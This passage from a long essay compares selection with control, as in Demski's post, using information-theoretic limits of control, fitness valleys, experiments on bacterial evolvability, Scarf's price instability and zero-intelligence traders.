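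Evolution has no final output, which matters for the best definition Demski could find, that search-type selection is "offline" and control is "online". An offline algorithm can perform badly for millions of steps as long as its last answer is good, whereas an online algorithm has to perform acceptably all the time, like software already serving customers.

Demski's example of an online problem is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Playing one machine doesn't affect the others, but he classes the problem as control because the gambler keeps every gain and loss. A population is in a similar position, because if it does badly enough for long enough it dies out, however fit its descendants would have been. Demski grants that evolution seems "much more like an online algorithm", but rather than class it as control, he concludes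 that his definition is missing something.

The case for control also has a gap, which the commenter who made the case partly acknowledged. A population tests many variants at the same time, although each organism follows only one path. A thermostat has only one room to control, while a population of a million can lose thousands of individuals to bad mutations and survive.

Selection and control seem to differ more clearly in how they use error. When a room is too cold, a thermostat turns the heater on rather than trying heating and cooling at random and keeping whichever works. By Campbell's criteria, blind variation can't use the direction of an error this way, so in natural selection, feedback affects only which variants remain.

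Another commenter made a related point with the example of a hot tub that is at 60°F and should be at 102°F. No pattern of switching the heater on and off will beat leaving it on until the water is warm, so there is nothing to search for. On this view, trial and error is for situations where nobody knows which actions bring the target closer. Demski replied that search often depends on knowledge too, as in chess, where the rules are completely known but programs still have to search. So lack of knowledge doesn't define search in general, but the hot-tub argument does describe *blind* selection, which must produce harmful variants along with useful ones because it has no way to distinguish them in advance.

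### Searching by control

In a separate discussion, a commenter proposed that evolution "searches using a process of iterative control", while humans "control using a process of iterative search". The commenter's example was a virus that keeps mutating while people try to wipe it out. In the short term, one could say that evolution steers the world towards states in which the virus still exists.

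Suppose one virus particle in a million is resistant to a drug, each dose kills 99% of the others, and the survivors multiply back to the original number between doses. Each dose multiplies the odds of resistance by 100, so the resistant share goes from one in a million to one half after three doses, and to 99% after four. Someone who tracks only the total number of particles would see it recover after each dose, much as the temperature of a heated room recovers after someone opens a window.

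A thermostat's response to cold is in place before the room first cools, but the virus population responds only if some particles are already resistant or mutate to become so in time. Otherwise, repeated doses that outpace the virus's growth will eliminate it.

Describing something as a controller also requires saying what it observes and what it does, as the commenter noted, whereas a search needs only an output. The virus population has no separate sensor, because the deaths of susceptible particles are both the measurement and the response. Over longer periods, one could describe evolution as steering the world towards well-adapted organisms, but the commenter thought it easier to treat organisms as outcomes of a search, because each results from far too many small steps to follow.

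The other half of the proposal fits a chess player, who compares many possible moves before making one that is final. Demski likewise treats a chess program as a controller that acts in the actual game and contains a search process. That search uses a model of the game, and natural selection has no such model.

### Kinds of system or kinds of analysis

At the end of his post, Demski suggests that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object, with each object better suited to one or the other. A game-playing program needs both, a selection analysis of how it compares moves and a control analysis of how it does against an opponent.

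Someone who helped write *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the paper that prompted the post, agreed with this suggestion in a comment. The commenter said the paper had considered only systems that search because, given an unfamiliar input, such a system should still pick something that scores well on its objective, while a controller is more likely to stop working. The commenter had little confidence in this argument, and suspected that systems without search could also behave coherently over a wide range of inputs.

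Another reader of *Selection vs Control* wanted to keep a difference in kind, proposing that search-type selection optimizes variables in a model, which may or may not match reality, whereas control acts directly on its environment. Natural selection would then be control, because it works on real organisms and has no model. But building ten real prototypes and keeping the best would not count as selection either, even though an engineer who does this is very clearly trying explicit options.

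For natural selection, it works better to treat the distinction as one between analyses, because the two labels make different kinds of claim. Demski notes in his post that calling something a selection process is a claim about what happens inside it, namely that it tries options and evaluates them. Calling something a controller is mostly a claim about its effects, whatever the mechanism. These claims are compatible, since a population contains variants that reproduce at different rates, and an observer can also ask how well the population copes with a changing environment.

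The two analyses can give different assessments of the same population. If an experimenter permanently swaps the fitnesses of A and B in the earlier population of a million with recurring mutation, nearly everyone has the better type again after 96 generations. An observer who looks only at the final output therefore finds almost complete success. An observer who treats the population as a controller also counts the losses along the way, which total about four offspring per place in the population, compared with the best possible reproduction. Such losses could drive the population extinct, whereas in a search program they would only be discarded trials.

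The distinction between selection and control is still useful for understanding mechanisms. A thermostat has no population of variants, so analysing it as selection means imagining options it never tries. Natural selection can be analysed as both selection and control because its trials are real events with lasting consequences.

### What a measurement is worth

Demski's distinction has no formula, but control theory offers a precise way to ask what feedback contributes. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much it can help. They measure control by how far it reduces uncertainty about a system's state. If the system is in state $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its uncertainty, or entropy, in bits is

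$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Let $X$ be the state before the controller acts, $X'$ the state afterwards, and $C$ the action. The mutual information $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits that the choice of action carries about the state. A controller that acts without measuring anything is *open-loop*, and its mutual information is zero. A *closed-loop* controller lets a measurement influence its action. The entropy it removes, $\Delta H_{\text{closed}} = H(X)-H(X')$, satisfies

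$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C),$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ is the most that any blind action could remove. Each bit of information is worth at most one additional bit of control.

In their simplest example, a switch is equally likely to be up or down, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. A blind controller achieves nothing, because the switch's position is just as uncertain after a flip. A controller with a perfect sensor flips the switch only when it is down, so the switch is always up afterwards. This controller uses 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of uncertainty.

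If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the switch ends in the wrong position 10% of the time. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the controller has removed 0.53 bits, which is all the information the sensor provides. A controller can also remove less than its sensor provides. If the switch starts in the down position only 20% of the time, the same sensor provides 0.36 bits, but following it removes only 0.25.

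Feedback isn't always necessary either. A spring that pushes the switch up from either position removes the whole bit of uncertainty without measuring anything. Touchette and Lloyd call such actions dissipative because they send several starting states to the same final one. Choosing among blind actions at random removes no more uncertainty than the best single one.

The term for blind action needs some care. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd specify that it is a maximum over all possible starting distributions, not just the actual one. An example with four boxes shows why. A ball is equally likely to be in any of them, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and the controller has two actions:

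- The first moves a ball from box 2 to box 1 and leaves a ball in any other box where it is.
- The second moves a ball from box 3 or 4 to box 1, from box 1 to box 3, and from box 2 to box 4.

Either action alone removes half a bit. A controller that measures whether the ball is in the first two boxes or the last two gains 1 bit and can then always get the ball into box 1. This removes 2 bits, which is more than the 0.5 bits from acting without measuring plus the 1 bit from the measurement. The bound still holds because an action taken without measuring can remove a full bit from a better starting distribution, such as a ball that is equally likely to be in box 1 or box 2.

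A controller may also need feedback just to keep uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd give the example of a chaotic system, in which small differences in the starting state grow quickly. If every available action at least doubles the range of possible positions at each step, the controller must gain at least 1 bit of information per step to keep that range from widening.

### Where natural selection gets its information

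Touchette and Lloyd proved their bound for control in general and didn't apply it to evolution. The application to natural selection here is derived from their result. Suppose a population starts with 100 individuals and has no mutation. Each founder is equally likely to be an A or a B, so there are 100 bits of uncertainty about their types. The "action" is the family tree that connects each member of a much later generation to one of the founders.

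If the types are equally fit, the family tree doesn't depend on them, so drift is a blind action. After enough generations everyone descends from a single founder, and the only uncertainty left is whether that founder was an A or a B, which is 1 bit. Drift has removed 99 bits without any information about the founders' types. No blind family tree can remove more than that from any starting distribution, because at least one founder's type always survives.

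The bound implies that removing the last bit as well takes at least 1 bit of information about the founders, ignoring the negligible chance that they are all the same type. If A's have a 10% advantage, the common ancestor will almost certainly be an A. The family tree then contains the required bit because the founders' types influenced which of them left descendants, so survival and reproduction act as the sensor in this model.

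Each generation provides little information. When the two types are equally common, learning which individual was the parent of a particular offspring provides about 0.0016 bits about which individuals belong to which type. This equals the cost of selection per individual in Hledík and colleagues' bound, because both measure how far the parents differ from a random sample of the population.

Mutation provides no such information if everyone mutates at the same rate, because who mutates then doesn't depend on type. But biased mutation can reduce uncertainty without information, as the spring does. If each of ten genes is equally likely to be a zero or a one, the genotype has 10 bits of uncertainty. Mutation that makes each gene a one with probability 0.9 lowers this to 4.7 bits.

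Reversing the fitnesses would separate the effects of biased mutation from those of survival. If zeros became the better versions, chemically biased mutation would keep producing ones, but survival would now favour zeros. Information about which version is currently better can therefore enter only through survival and reproduction, unless usefulness also influences which mutations occur, which would be coupling in Kronfeldner's sense.

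The bound is limited in a way that optimization power isn't, because entropy doesn't rank outcomes. A population certain to end up all B has removed just as much uncertainty as one certain to end up all A. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) describes later work by Delvenne and Sandberg that extended the analysis to more general cost functions, which can rank outcomes.

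The bound also doesn't settle whether natural selection is control. A sieve counts as closed-loop in this accounting too, since whether it keeps a pebble depends on the pebble's size. The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system is the founders and the controller is whatever determines who reproduces, selection uses feedback. If the differences in fitness are part of the system, there is no separate controller, and selection is a dissipative process like the spring. The same choice applies to the thermostat, because if it counts as part of the room, the room returns to 20 degrees without any outside measurement.

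## How selection differs from planning

Planning means comparing possible actions in a model of the world before taking one, as a chess player does when thinking several moves ahead. Natural selection also compares options, since some variants leave more copies than others, but the comparison happens through real organisms living and reproducing. The difference matters most when the best step looks bad at first or when conditions are about to change.

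### Searching the world and searching a map

John Wentworth's LessWrong post *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) shows that one algorithm can run either on real things or on a model of them. Suppose someone wants the heaviest rock in a pile that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. With a balance scale, they can check the rocks one at a time, discard any heavier than the reference, and keep the heaviest remaining rock found so far. Or they can weigh every rock, enter the masses in a spreadsheet, and make the same comparisons between numbers. They then have to find the chosen rock in the pile.

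The spreadsheet can be compiled before the task is known and then used for many tasks. If it lists 1,000 rocks in order of mass, finding the best match for a new reference weight takes about ten comparisons, instead of up to 2,000 with the balance. But such a map takes effort to make and introduces new errors, such as those from a badly calibrated scale. It also contains only what its maker chose to record. As a commenter pointed out, a list of masses is useless if the task is to find the most beautiful rock.

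Demski grouped evolution with search programs, but Wentworth's division puts it with thermostats because evolution operates directly on the world. He argues that a well-defined search space exists only in a model, and that evolution samples only a small part of the space of DNA sequences. In the ten-gene example, the list of 1,024 genotypes is part of the observer's model. A population could get from ten zeros to nine ones, one gene at a time, with fewer than 100 of those genotypes ever appearing in it.

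Another commenter doubted that the distinction is real, because a spreadsheet is also a physical object and the two methods merely store information in different places. Both points are true, but where a trial takes place determines what a failure affects. Rejecting a row in a spreadsheet does nothing to the rock, whereas natural selection removes a genotype through the deaths or childlessness of the organisms that carry it.

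### Dennett's creatures

Daniel Dennett's "Tower of Generate and Test" ranks organisms by where they can run their trials. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Towers and Trees*, describes its four levels:

- *Darwinian creatures* adapt only through mutation and natural selection.
- *Skinnerian creatures*, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also learn by trial and error during their lives.
- *Popperian creatures*, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, can test behavior internally and discard bad options without carrying them out.
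- *Gregorian creatures*, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools they get from others, especially language.

In the mouse-on-ice example from the causal definition of agency, the mouse is Skinnerian because it learns only from earlier rounds. A Popperian mouse that saw someone move the cheese could change direction in the next round.

Every level of the tower involves generating options and testing them, so planning and selection have this process in common. Dennett argued in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (1974) that psychology must not explain intelligence by assuming it, and he used Darwin's theory as an example of how to avoid this. If a planner's ideas arise blindly, as Campbell thought creative ideas do, then planning also involves blind selection, except that the planner's failures happen in a model.

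In a reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, Dennett (2019) admitted that he had "skimped" on how evolution could turn Skinnerian creatures into Popperian ones, which have such an inner testing ground. He offered only a sketch of an answer.

### An explicitly represented objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition concerns what happens inside the system, so a bottle cap isn't an optimizer, even though it keeps water in the bottle.

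Natural selection arguably meets the first requirement, since a population contains many variants, some of which persist. It fails the second because nothing in the population of A's and B's stores the numbers 1.1 and 1, which are a biologist's summary of how many offspring the two types leave. Schneider's ev simulation, by contrast, has an instruction that counts each organism's binding mistakes, and without it the program would have no basis for selecting.

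The environment doesn't represent the objective. A cold climate can cause animals to evolve thick fur without representing that as a goal, because a representation can be mistaken, as von Bülow said of beliefs, and a climate can't be mistaken about which fur keeps an animal warm. If causing an outcome were enough to represent it as a goal, the shape of a bottle cap would represent the goal of keeping water in.

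The result changes if the system includes the plant breeder, who has a preferred flower in mind. But a breeder who grows every seed and keeps the prettiest plants is still testing them in the ground, so a system can meet the definition without planning.

Hubinger and colleagues compare the training of an AI system to evolution, which they describe as selecting organisms, to a first approximation, for inclusive fitness. In their account, plants follow rules of behavior that evolution selected in advance, while human brains run their own searches, which is why humans can do things that are new in evolutionary history, such as building computers.

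In *On Goal-Models*, a February 2026 post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests that a goal is a model of how someone wants the world to be, rather than a function that scores every possible outcome. An architect may keep working towards the ideal cathedral they have in mind without being able to say how much worse one flawed cathedral is than another.

Ngo also connects this to Demski's distinction between selection and control. He writes that people who are close to a goal can steer towards it, but a student who hopes to run a large company is too far away and must first choose between plans. A commenter objected that the student gets only one career, so the student's case is still control. Ngo calls his idea "fairly inchoate" because he doesn't know exactly what a world-model is. The idea makes it easier to attribute explicit goals to people, but not to natural selection, because a population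 contains neither a scoring rule nor a picture of a better-adapted population.

### Crossing a fitness valley

A planner can accept a loss now for the sake of a larger gain later. To test whether selection can do the same, suppose 1,000 asexual individuals have a fitness of 1. One mutation lowers fitness to 0.99, and a second mutation, useful only in combination with the first, raises it to 1.1. Kimura's formula gives the probability that a single mutant with fitness $1+s$ will eventually take over a population of $N$:

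$$u=\frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}.$$

With $s=-0.01$ and $N=1{,}000$, $u$ is about 4 in 100 billion. For a mutation with no effect on fitness, it is 1 in 1,000, so a 1% fitness disadvantage makes a mutation about 24 million times less likely to take over. The formula depends on the population size and the mutation's present effect, not on what a later mutation might do. Raising the double mutant's fitness from 1.1 to 11 would leave $u$ unchanged.

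A breeder who knew all three fitnesses and could identify the mutants would instead let only the first mutant's descendants reproduce until they made up the whole population. If each offspring has a 1 in 100,000 chance of acquiring each mutation, the first mutation appears after about 100 generations on average and, with this breeding, the second appears about 100 generations later. Losing 1% of offspring for 100 generations adds up to one generation's offspring, and the 10% gain makes up for that loss in ten generations.

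Without a breeder, the first mutation doesn't have to take over before the second appears, because the second can arise in a first mutant's line before that line dies out. Population geneticists call this *stochastic tunnelling*. A first mutant's line contains about 100 individuals on average before it dies out, so there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of them acquires the second mutation. The double mutant then has about an 18% chance of taking over. Together these figures give an average wait of about 550,000 generations, compared with about 2.4 trillion for the first mutation alone to take over. In a population of a million, the wait is only about 550 generations, because first mutants appear 1,000 times as often.

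Populations can therefore cross fitness valleys, but this isn't proof of planning, since simulated annealing can cross them by chance. The better test is whether the first step depends on the value of the second. First mutants leave the same average number of offspring whether the double mutant would be very fit or sterile, whereas a breeder who expected the double mutant to be sterile would discard them.

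### Announcing a change in advance

In the causal test of agency, the experimenter makes a mechanism intervention, such as swapping the fitnesses of A and B, and waits for the frequencies to settle. Because of this wait, the test gives the same result whether a system adapts before it first experiences the new conditions or only after many deaths.

An announcement can separate the two. Suppose a forecast predicts that a change of climate will swap the fitnesses in generation $T$, and let $x_t$ be the share of A's in generation $t$. Under natural selection alone,

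$$P(x_t\mid \text{swap at }T,\ \text{announced})=P(x_t\mid\text{no swap})\qquad\text{for all } t\le T.$$

The population is still nearly all A's when the climate changes, so it suffers the same losses as it would without a forecast. A breeder with a store of B seed could avoid almost all of these losses by sowing it just before the change. The breeder would be responding to the forecast rather than to the future itself, using a model of how each type grows in each climate to decide to sow B.

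A test for planning has to announce a coming change in a new way, because organisms respond to familiar signs of change. Many trees stop growing and drop their leaves as the days shorten, before the frost arrives. Short days have preceded frost for many generations, and trees that ignored them presumably left fewer descendants. A response to day length therefore can't show whether a tree is planning or has inherited a useful habit. A response to a weather forecast would show that it is planning.

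Natural selection fails this test, but so does a mouse that learns only from its own rewards. The test therefore separates Popperian creatures from both Skinnerian and Darwinian ones. Even a planner will fail if its model doesn't connect the announcement to the choice it faces.

### Development that generalizes

The strongest case against sharply contrasting selection with foresight is that evolution can prepare organisms for environments their ancestors never met. In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) point out that learning systems, like evolution, improve in small steps, yet use past experience to guide future behavior. They think formal links between evolution and learning might explain how evolution produces such apparently intelligent designs. *Evolutionary Connectionism* makes the link more specific by treating selection for beneficial correlations between an organism's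 traits as equivalent to a kind of reinforcement learning.

*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea in a simulation. A network of interacting genes controlled the development of an insect-like creature with four features, including its forewings and antennae. There were eight target combinations of these features, but the population was exposed to only three, one after another. The program accepted a mutation only if it raised fitness in the *current* environment. The researchers then gave the evolved network random starting conditions and recorded which creatures it tended to produce.

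| Conditions during evolution | What development tended to produce |
|---|---|
| Target changes every 2 generations | One compromise, matching none of the three targets |
| Target changes every 4 million generations | Only the first target |
| Target changes every 40,000 generations | All three targets and, less often, three new combinations |
| Target changes every 20,000 generations, with a cost for gene connections that favors having few of them | All eight combinations |

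Without a penalty on connections, the network at first became better at producing both the three targets it had been exposed to and new ones. Later it kept improving on the familiar targets but got worse on the others, which machine learning researchers call overfitting. The penalty made the network drop accidental associations between features, such as wings that happened to appear with a tail in the three examples. The penalty had to be moderate, because a very high one prevented the network from learning anything useful.

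This is more than a memory of earlier targets. It resembles a map in that information from past environments proved useful for tasks that had not yet arisen. But all eight targets were built from the same parts, which development had come to favor. A target that needed a new kind of wing would probably have become harder to reach. Kouvaris and colleagues compare evolution's success to that of learning systems that predict well when the future shares regularities with the past, and do not claim that evolution sees ahead.

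The network influences which variants appear, as a planner does, but it doesn't compare them before they exist. Each creature still has to develop, and the environment determines its fitness.

### Bacteria that evolved to switch

Wagner (2022) lamented the lack of much experimental evidence that organisms evolve to become better at evolving. *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, *Science*, 2025) provided some, from a three-year experiment on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. One form of the bacterium makes extra cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of a liquid, while another form doesn't. The experiment required lineages to keep evolving back and forth between the two forms.

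The experiment had four populations of eight lineages each. A lineage had six days to lose the mat-forming ability and three days to regain it. Each new round started from a single colony of the required form, so the next switch always needed a new mutation. If a lineage failed, the researchers replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.

One population went extinct at round 48. Two others evolved faulty DNA repair, which raised mutation rates across the genome about 300-fold and 350-fold. The fourth lasted all 80 rounds and evolved a more localized source of mutations. The researchers identified 548 mutations in 84 of its genes, but the switches increasingly came from a single regulatory gene that contained a seven-letter stretch of DNA prone to copying errors.

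An extra copy of this stretch of DNA disables the gene, which turns on mat formation, and removing the copy restores the gene. Extra copies also make further errors of this kind more likely. With five extra copies, the error rate at this gene was about 10,000 times the original rate, while the mutation rate across the genome hadn't risen. As these switches became common, the share of lineages that died out per round fell from 26% to 10%.

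Several of the earlier mutations had been useful because they increased the gene's activity, which produced the form required at the time. High activity also happened to make the copying errors more frequent, and selection among lineages could then favor those that switched reliably. Barnett and colleagues conclude that the result depended on selection both among cells and among lineages. The simulation by Kouvaris and colleagues had no competing lineages, so some kinds of ability to adapt can evolve without such competition.

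The Max Planck Society's press release about the experiment, *Adaptation with foresight* (2025), presents the results as a challenge to the view that evolution lacks foresight. But the paper calls natural selection "a blind process" whose products can appear to have foresight, and describes the experiment's strict selection on lineages as "contrived". It also argues that disease-causing bacteria face similar conditions when they repeatedly have to escape a host's immune system. Many of these bacteria have genes with the same kind of error-prone repeats.

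The mutations are no longer blind in every sense, since these errors are common at this gene partly because switching helped earlier lineages survive. But they are just as common when switching would be fatal, so their frequency reflects past environments rather than the present or next one. If the next challenge were an antibiotic, errors in this gene wouldn't by themselves create resistance, though they could help indirectly by giving lineages that switch early more time to acquire other useful mutations. When lineages lost the mat by changing the number of repeats, 21% of the switches came with additional mutations, compared with 6% when they lost it in other ways.

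A follow-up experiment is the clearest evidence against foresight. The researchers started 32 lineages from a mat-forming genotype that had one extra copy of the repeat and 42 switches in its past. They made the populations 30 times smaller and required a switch every day. Anyone who knew the history could have predicted that the bacteria would have to lose the mat and then regain it. Most lineages lost it by dropping the extra copy, which made another switch so unlikely that every one of them died out the next day. The lineages that lasted had added three copies instead. After ten rounds, surviving lineages had eight extra copies on average, and some had as many as 16.

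## Price adjustment and selection among firms in markets

Unlike bacteria, people who trade or run firms can forecast, at least a little. But prices and the mix of firms both change without anyone having to plan the overall result. They change in different ways, so each needs its own test.

### How excess demand moves prices

The excess demand for a good is the quantity that people want to buy at current prices minus the quantity on offer. Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, uses the simplest rule for how prices respond to it. If $p_i$ is the price of good $i$ and $f_i$ is its excess demand,

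$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=f_i(p_1,\dots,p_n).$$

Suppose buyers want $100-p$ loaves of bread at price $p$, and bakers offer $p$ loaves. At a price of 30, buyers want 40 more loaves than the bakers offer, so the price rises. It stops at the equilibrium price of 50, where excess demand is zero.

The economist Léon Walras called this process *tâtonnement*, or groping. In the usual version of the model, no one trades until every market is in equilibrium, as if an auctioneer called out prices, collected everyone's orders, and revised the prices until the orders matched. *The Stability of a Competitive Economy* (Negishi, 1962) reports an objection by Tjalling Koopmans, who found it difficult to trace the rule to any individual's behavior. If all buyers and sellers take prices as given, none of them changes prices.

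Price adjustment resembles control, since it adjusts one actual set of prices according to the direction of the error. Tâtonnement does share one feature with search programs, since it can try out prices without consequences because people trade only at the final ones. In real markets, people trade while prices are still moving, and each trade changes who owns what, which can shift the equilibrium.

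### An ordering that leaves most outcomes unranked

Negishi describes the market as a computational device for allocating resources, and notes that Vilfredo Pareto had compared it to a computing machine. The comparison rests on the *first welfare theorem*, which assumes that everyone would always prefer a little more of something, that every good has a market, and that people affect each other only through trade. Under these assumptions, any competitive equilibrium is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no feasible alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

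The proof is that in equilibrium, anything a person prefers to what they have costs more than they can afford, and anything they like equally well costs at least as much as what they have. An alternative that made some people better off and no one worse off would therefore cost more in total than all the available goods are worth, so it isn't feasible.

The Pareto ordering ranks very few outcomes against each other. There are 66 ways to give two people up to ten whole loaves, including those that waste some. If both people always want more bread, all 11 divisions that use every loaf are efficient. Yudkowsky's formula still works with this incomplete ordering, but it gives 6.0 bits both to an even split and to giving one person everything, because no other outcome ranks at least as high as either. Giving each person four loaves and wasting two scores 3.5 bits, yet the Pareto ordering doesn't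 rank it below giving one person all ten.

To rank the efficient outcomes, an observer has to weigh one person's gain against another's. Economists sometimes avoid this by treating total demand as if it came from one representative consumer with a single utility function. William Gorman showed in 1953 that this works for every distribution of income only if everyone would spend an extra dollar in the same way. If rich people would spend it on travel and poor people on food, moving income between them changes total demand even though prices and total income stay the same, whereas a single consumer's demand would not change.

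Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the early 1970s how little remains without such conditions. Suppose someone writes down any continuous excess demand functions that meet two requirements:

- Multiplying all prices by the same number changes nothing.
- The total value of excess demand is zero, $\sum_i p_i f_i=0$, because people spend exactly what they earn. This is Walras's law.

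Suppose excess demands vary continuously with prices, depend only on relative prices, and always have a total value of zero. For any range of relative prices bounded away from zero, some economy has exactly those excess demands. It needs only as many consumers as goods, and each consumer can have ordinary preferences and maximize utility perfectly. Individual rationality therefore doesn't guarantee that prices converge, or that any simple quantity rises as prices adjust.

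### Prices that settle and prices that circle

Prices do converge under some conditions. One is that all goods are *gross substitutes*, meaning that a rise in the price of any one of them increases the excess demand for all the others. For example, people buy more coffee when tea becomes more expensive. In 1959 Kenneth Arrow, Henry Block and Leonid Hurwicz proved that prices then approach equilibrium from any starting point, which Negishi considers the most important result in the field.

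With Scarf's rule, the squared distance to the equilibrium prices $p^*$ is a Lyapunov function. By Walras's law,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac12\sum_i (p_i-p_i^*)^2=\sum_i (p_i-p_i^*)f_i(p)=-\sum_i p_i^* f_i(p).$$

If the goods are gross substitutes, the last sum is positive whenever prices are out of equilibrium, so the distance keeps falling. Such an economy is an optimizing system by Flint's definition, with the equilibrium as its target.

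Scarf constructed an economy in which this fails. Three people each own one unit of a different good. The owner of good 1 wants goods 1 and 2, the owner of good 2 wants goods 2 and 3, and the owner of good 3 wants goods 3 and 1. Each uses the two goods in equal amounts, like left and right shoes, so more of one is worthless without more of the other. The excess demand for good 1 is

$$f_1=\frac{p_3}{p_1+p_3}-\frac{p_2}{p_1+p_2}.$$

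If good 2 becomes more expensive, the owner of good 1 can afford fewer pairs, and the demand for good 1 falls. The goods are therefore not gross substitutes. In equilibrium all three prices are equal, but Scarf shows that the product $p_1p_2p_3$ and the sum of the squared prices both stay constant as prices adjust. If that sum is 3, the equilibrium prices are all 1 and their product is 1. Any other starting prices with the same sum have a smaller product, so they never reach equilibrium. If good 1 starts at 1.30 and the others at 0.81, each price rises and falls between 0.67 and 1.30 forever.

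Like the circling rock-paper-scissors population, these prices fail Flint's test because nothing returns them to their original loop after a push.

A small change in preferences makes the prices converge. Suppose each person spends half their income on each of the two goods they want, instead of insisting on equal amounts. The excess demand for good 1 becomes $(p_3-p_1)/2p_1$, and the sum that determines whether the distance falls becomes

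$$\frac12\left(\frac{p_3}{p_1}+\frac{p_1}{p_2}+\frac{p_2}{p_3}-3\right),$$

which is positive unless all three prices are equal. This is a borderline case of gross substitutes, since the price of good 2 no longer affects the demand for good 1 at all. The owners, the goods they want, the equilibrium prices and the adjustment rule are the same as before. Only people's willingness to substitute one good for another has changed.

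Scarf also gave examples with smoother preferences, in which prices that start near the equilibrium move away from it and settle into a limit cycle. These economies do satisfy Flint's definition, with the cycle as the target, although supply never equals demand in every market at once. An economy can therefore be an optimizing system without approaching an efficient outcome.

Scarf considered three interpretations of his results: real markets might cycle, the adjustment rule might be wrong, or the preferences might be too unusual to matter. More than forty years later, Anderson and colleagues ran the first laboratory test, reported in *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004). They gave people Scarf's preferences and had them trade in a double auction, where buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and anyone can accept an offer at any time. Unlike in tâtonnement,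 people traded out of equilibrium, but average prices still circled in the predicted direction when the model predicted a cycle and converged when it predicted convergence.

Goeree and Lindsay (2016), *Market design and the stability of general equilibrium*, replicated the cycling and found that it made trade less efficient and its gains less equal. They also found that prices in Scarf's economy converged quickly under a different trading format, which they call a schedule market. This fits Kumar and Shubik's theoretical point, in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, that the same equilibrium can be stable under one way of adjusting prices and unstable under another. The experiments therefore count against Scarf's second interpretation for double auctions but not for markets in general. They can't test the third, because the experimenters supplied the preferences.

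### Traders who bid at random

If price adjustment depends so much on the rules of trade, it may need little from the traders. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) tested this by replacing people with programs that bid at random. Each of six buyers had a private value for every unit it could buy, and each of six sellers had a private cost for every unit it could sell.

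In one version, every bid and asking price was a random number between 0 and 200. In the other, each buyer bid a random number between 0 and its own value, and each seller asked a random number between its own cost and 200, so no program could trade at a loss. Gode and Sunder called this restriction a budget constraint. Neither kind of program had memory or learned.

Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the traders' total profit divided by the largest possible total. *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (Duffy, 2006) reports their figures as 78.3% for the unconstrained programs, 98.7% for the constrained ones, and 97.6% for human traders in the same market. They concluded that the market's structure could largely substitute for intelligence.

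*On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) gives an example that helps explain why random bids do so well. Six buyers have values of 140, 125, 110, 95, 80 and 65, and six sellers have costs of 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 and 55. If they all trade, their total profit is 360. A seventh buyer values the good at 50, and a seventh seller has a cost of 60, so those two should stay out.

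- Prices don't affect efficiency, because whatever a buyer overpays, a seller gains. Only who trades matters.
- The right people tend to trade first. A constrained buyer with a value of 140 bids above 50 in 64% of attempts, while the seventh buyer never does.
- Mistakes near the margin are cheap. If the seventh buyer displaces the sixth, total profit falls by only 15, or about 4%.

The same example shows why prices settle within a trading period. If the keenest traders trade first, the price of the first trade can be anywhere from 30 to 140. Once only the sixth buyer and sixth seller are left, the price must be between 55 and 65. The range narrows because traders leave the market, not because anyone discovers the equilibrium price.

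Brewer and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the value and cost from each completed trade to new traders, so that supply and demand never shrank. Prices still converged among human traders but not among the random programs.

Others found that the result depends on details of the auction. Cliff and Bruten's *Zero is Not Enough* shows that average prices among random bidders can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetric. In Gode and Sunder's auction, every trade cancelled all outstanding offers, which gave the remaining programs another chance to bid. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari's *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior* (2008) reports simulations with 200 traders in which efficiency averaged 91.0% under this rule, but 49.7% when offers stayed open and each trader could bid only once.

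Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object to the term "budget constraint". Auction organizers can stop a buyer with $200 from bidding $201, but not from bidding $150 for something worth $120 to her, because they don't know what it is worth to her. The refusal to trade at a loss comes from the traders rather than the market, so Gjerstad and Shachat attribute the rise in efficiency from 78.3% to 98.7% to the traders.

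They also deny that prices converge when the random programs trade. Within a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 among these programs and 1.70 among people. It was 1.74 among programs that formed simple beliefs about which offers others would accept.

High efficiency thus required less intelligence than stable prices did. Sunder (2023) likewise writes in *The importance of structural rationality* that some market outcomes are robust to traders' intelligence, while others are sensitive to it. The random programs supply blind variation, and the auction keeps the best bid and asking price until a trade occurs. But no program copies a successful bid, so the process is repeated filtering rather than cumulative selection.

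### Alchian's travellers and Becker's shoppers

Selection among firms works over longer periods. Armen Alchian proposed it as a foundation for economics in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that firms can't maximize profit under uncertainty, because each action has a range of possible results. But firms that make losses close, whatever the reasons for their actions, and economists can often predict the characteristics of those that survive.

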